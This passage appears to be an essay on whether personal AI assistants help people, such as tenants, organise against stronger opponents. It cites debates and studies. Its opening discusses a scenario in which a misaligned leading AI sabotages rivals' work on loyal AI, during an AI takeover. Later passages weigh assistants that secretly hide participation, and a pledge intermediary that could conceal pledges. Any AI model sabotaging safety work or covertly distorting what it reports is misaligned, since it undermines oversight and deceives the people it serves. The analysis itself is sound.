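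Kokotajlo replies that nobody would be able to build the defender. In his scenario, people have not yet learned to make an AI loyal to anyone, and the leading AI's only close competitor is misaligned too. If a small company or a university later found out how to make an AI loyal, the leading AI could sabotage its work. He also fears that a trustworthy AI six months behind the leader would lose, and says he would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months. Tom Davidson, a co-author of *AI-enabled Coups*, answers that a takeover would need years of physical construction, so a six-month gap might not matter.

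Kokotajlo agrees that slower progress would leave more room for defence, that general hostility to open models is becoming riskier, and that a single dominant AI should not be the only plan. The two disagree about whether a trustworthy AI would be close behind the leader. Epoch's figure of four months falls between Kokotajlo's three and six. But he was writing about a period in which AI improves much faster than it does now, so four months would mean a far larger difference in ability.

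Much of the help the tenant needs is easier to provide than protection against a superhuman persuader. A weak model can count how many invitations arrived, or show her that a draft no longer contains its demand. It would help less if a far more capable assistant gave her neighbour a plausible reason to stay at home.

*Guardian Angels*, a 2026 proposal, would tailor the defender more closely to its user, with a model meant to reproduce that person's values and preferences. A more accurate model would also reveal more about the user to an opponent who stole it.

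Jan Kulveit, who was lead author on *Gradual Disempowerment*, has a different objection, which applies even if every personal AI is perfectly loyal. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (Kulveit, 2025) argues that companies and states will presumably have AI representatives too, and can pay for better ones. A person can sometimes outwit a large company today because the company also has to think with human brains. Kulveit expects a cheap personal model to lose to the most capable one a company can buy.

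Companies could also design their AIs to share information and pursue one strategy, whereas personal AIs would serve people who want different things. If the tenants' forty agents negotiated separately with the landlord's, each might accept a small private concession and leave the others to continue the dispute without it. Kulveit thinks personal representatives help somewhat, but people also need institutions, especially a state that works to empower its citizens. His group had planned to test how AIs of unequal ability bargain, but cut nearly all of that work for lack of money, so the size of the disadvantage is unknown.

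### How AI could make resistance easier

People have never seen everything that others are doing, so it may be wrong to judge assistants that hide some of it against full visibility, as the chokepoint argument does. In the simple model of hidden participation, suppose a block has two committed households and that, without assistants, people hear of only half of those taking part. Four households then join in. If everyone instead has an assistant that reports on all the neighbours but secretly hides a tenth of the participation, about fourteen join in. The tenants would be better off with an assistant that hides a little than with none, and an opponent who wanted to undo the gain would have to interfere more heavily and risk discovery.

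On this opposite view, organising has always been expensive, and most people who share a grievance never form a group. Tenants without staff or lawyers gain more from cheap help than a landlord who already has both. Pattison and colleagues expect users' agents to find shared grievances, compare the small print in contracts, and coordinate complaints or departures.

Forethought argues that near-term AI could make it much easier for groups to coordinate, work through disagreements and hold each other to account, and it has sketched tools for this. In one design, each person's assistant keeps a private profile of what its user wants and searches a registry for people who want the same. The assistant reveals only enough for both sides to decide whether to talk. Tenants in thirty buildings could find each other this way before any of them had complained in public. In another design, an AI interviews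 between 3 and 300 people separately, maps where they disagree and proposes a decision. It then revises the proposal in response to their objections until everyone can accept it.

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested something like the second design. Their Habermas Machine collects each person's written opinion on a political question and drafts several statements for the group. It predicts how each member would rank the drafts and selects the one with the widest predicted support. The members criticise that statement, and the machine writes a new version. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues reported in 2024 on experiments with more than 5,700 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points.

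Those gains are modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. The researchers also brought the groups together and paid them, so the experiments did not test how people find each other or whether they turn up. The experiments do suggest that an AI can help people who disagree settle on a common demand, which the tenants will need to do when some want to withhold their rent and others only want to write a letter.

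An AI could also collect conditional promises. Granovetter's second crowd stops at one rioter, but if all 100 people had privately told a trusted intermediary their thresholds, it could have worked out that each would take part if all the others did. Tenants could likewise pledge to withhold their rent if twenty others do. The intermediary would publish the names only once enough tenants had pledged, so nobody would have to go first.

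Forethought's designers warn that the same tools could help companies fix prices or a small group plot a coup. Landlords may already have used software to fix rents. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, alleging that competing landlords used its rent-recommendation software to share confidential data and keep rents up. RealPage denied wrongdoing and agreed to settle in 2025. Kulveit's objection implies that the better-funded side may gain the most from any tool that makes agreement easier.

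A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter asks who would control the layer at which people reach agreements. An intermediary that collects pledges would know exactly who is wavering and what would persuade them to join. In Granovetter's second crowd, it could lower the turnout from 100 to 1 by concealing a single pledge from either of the two people with a threshold of 2. Without that pledge, no group larger than one has enough members to satisfy everybody in it. Few real groups are so finely balanced. But the secrecy that protects people who pledge would also protect the intermediary, because nobody would see the list if it announced that too few had signed up. The tenants could guard against this by registering each pledge with two unconnected services and checking that both report the same number.
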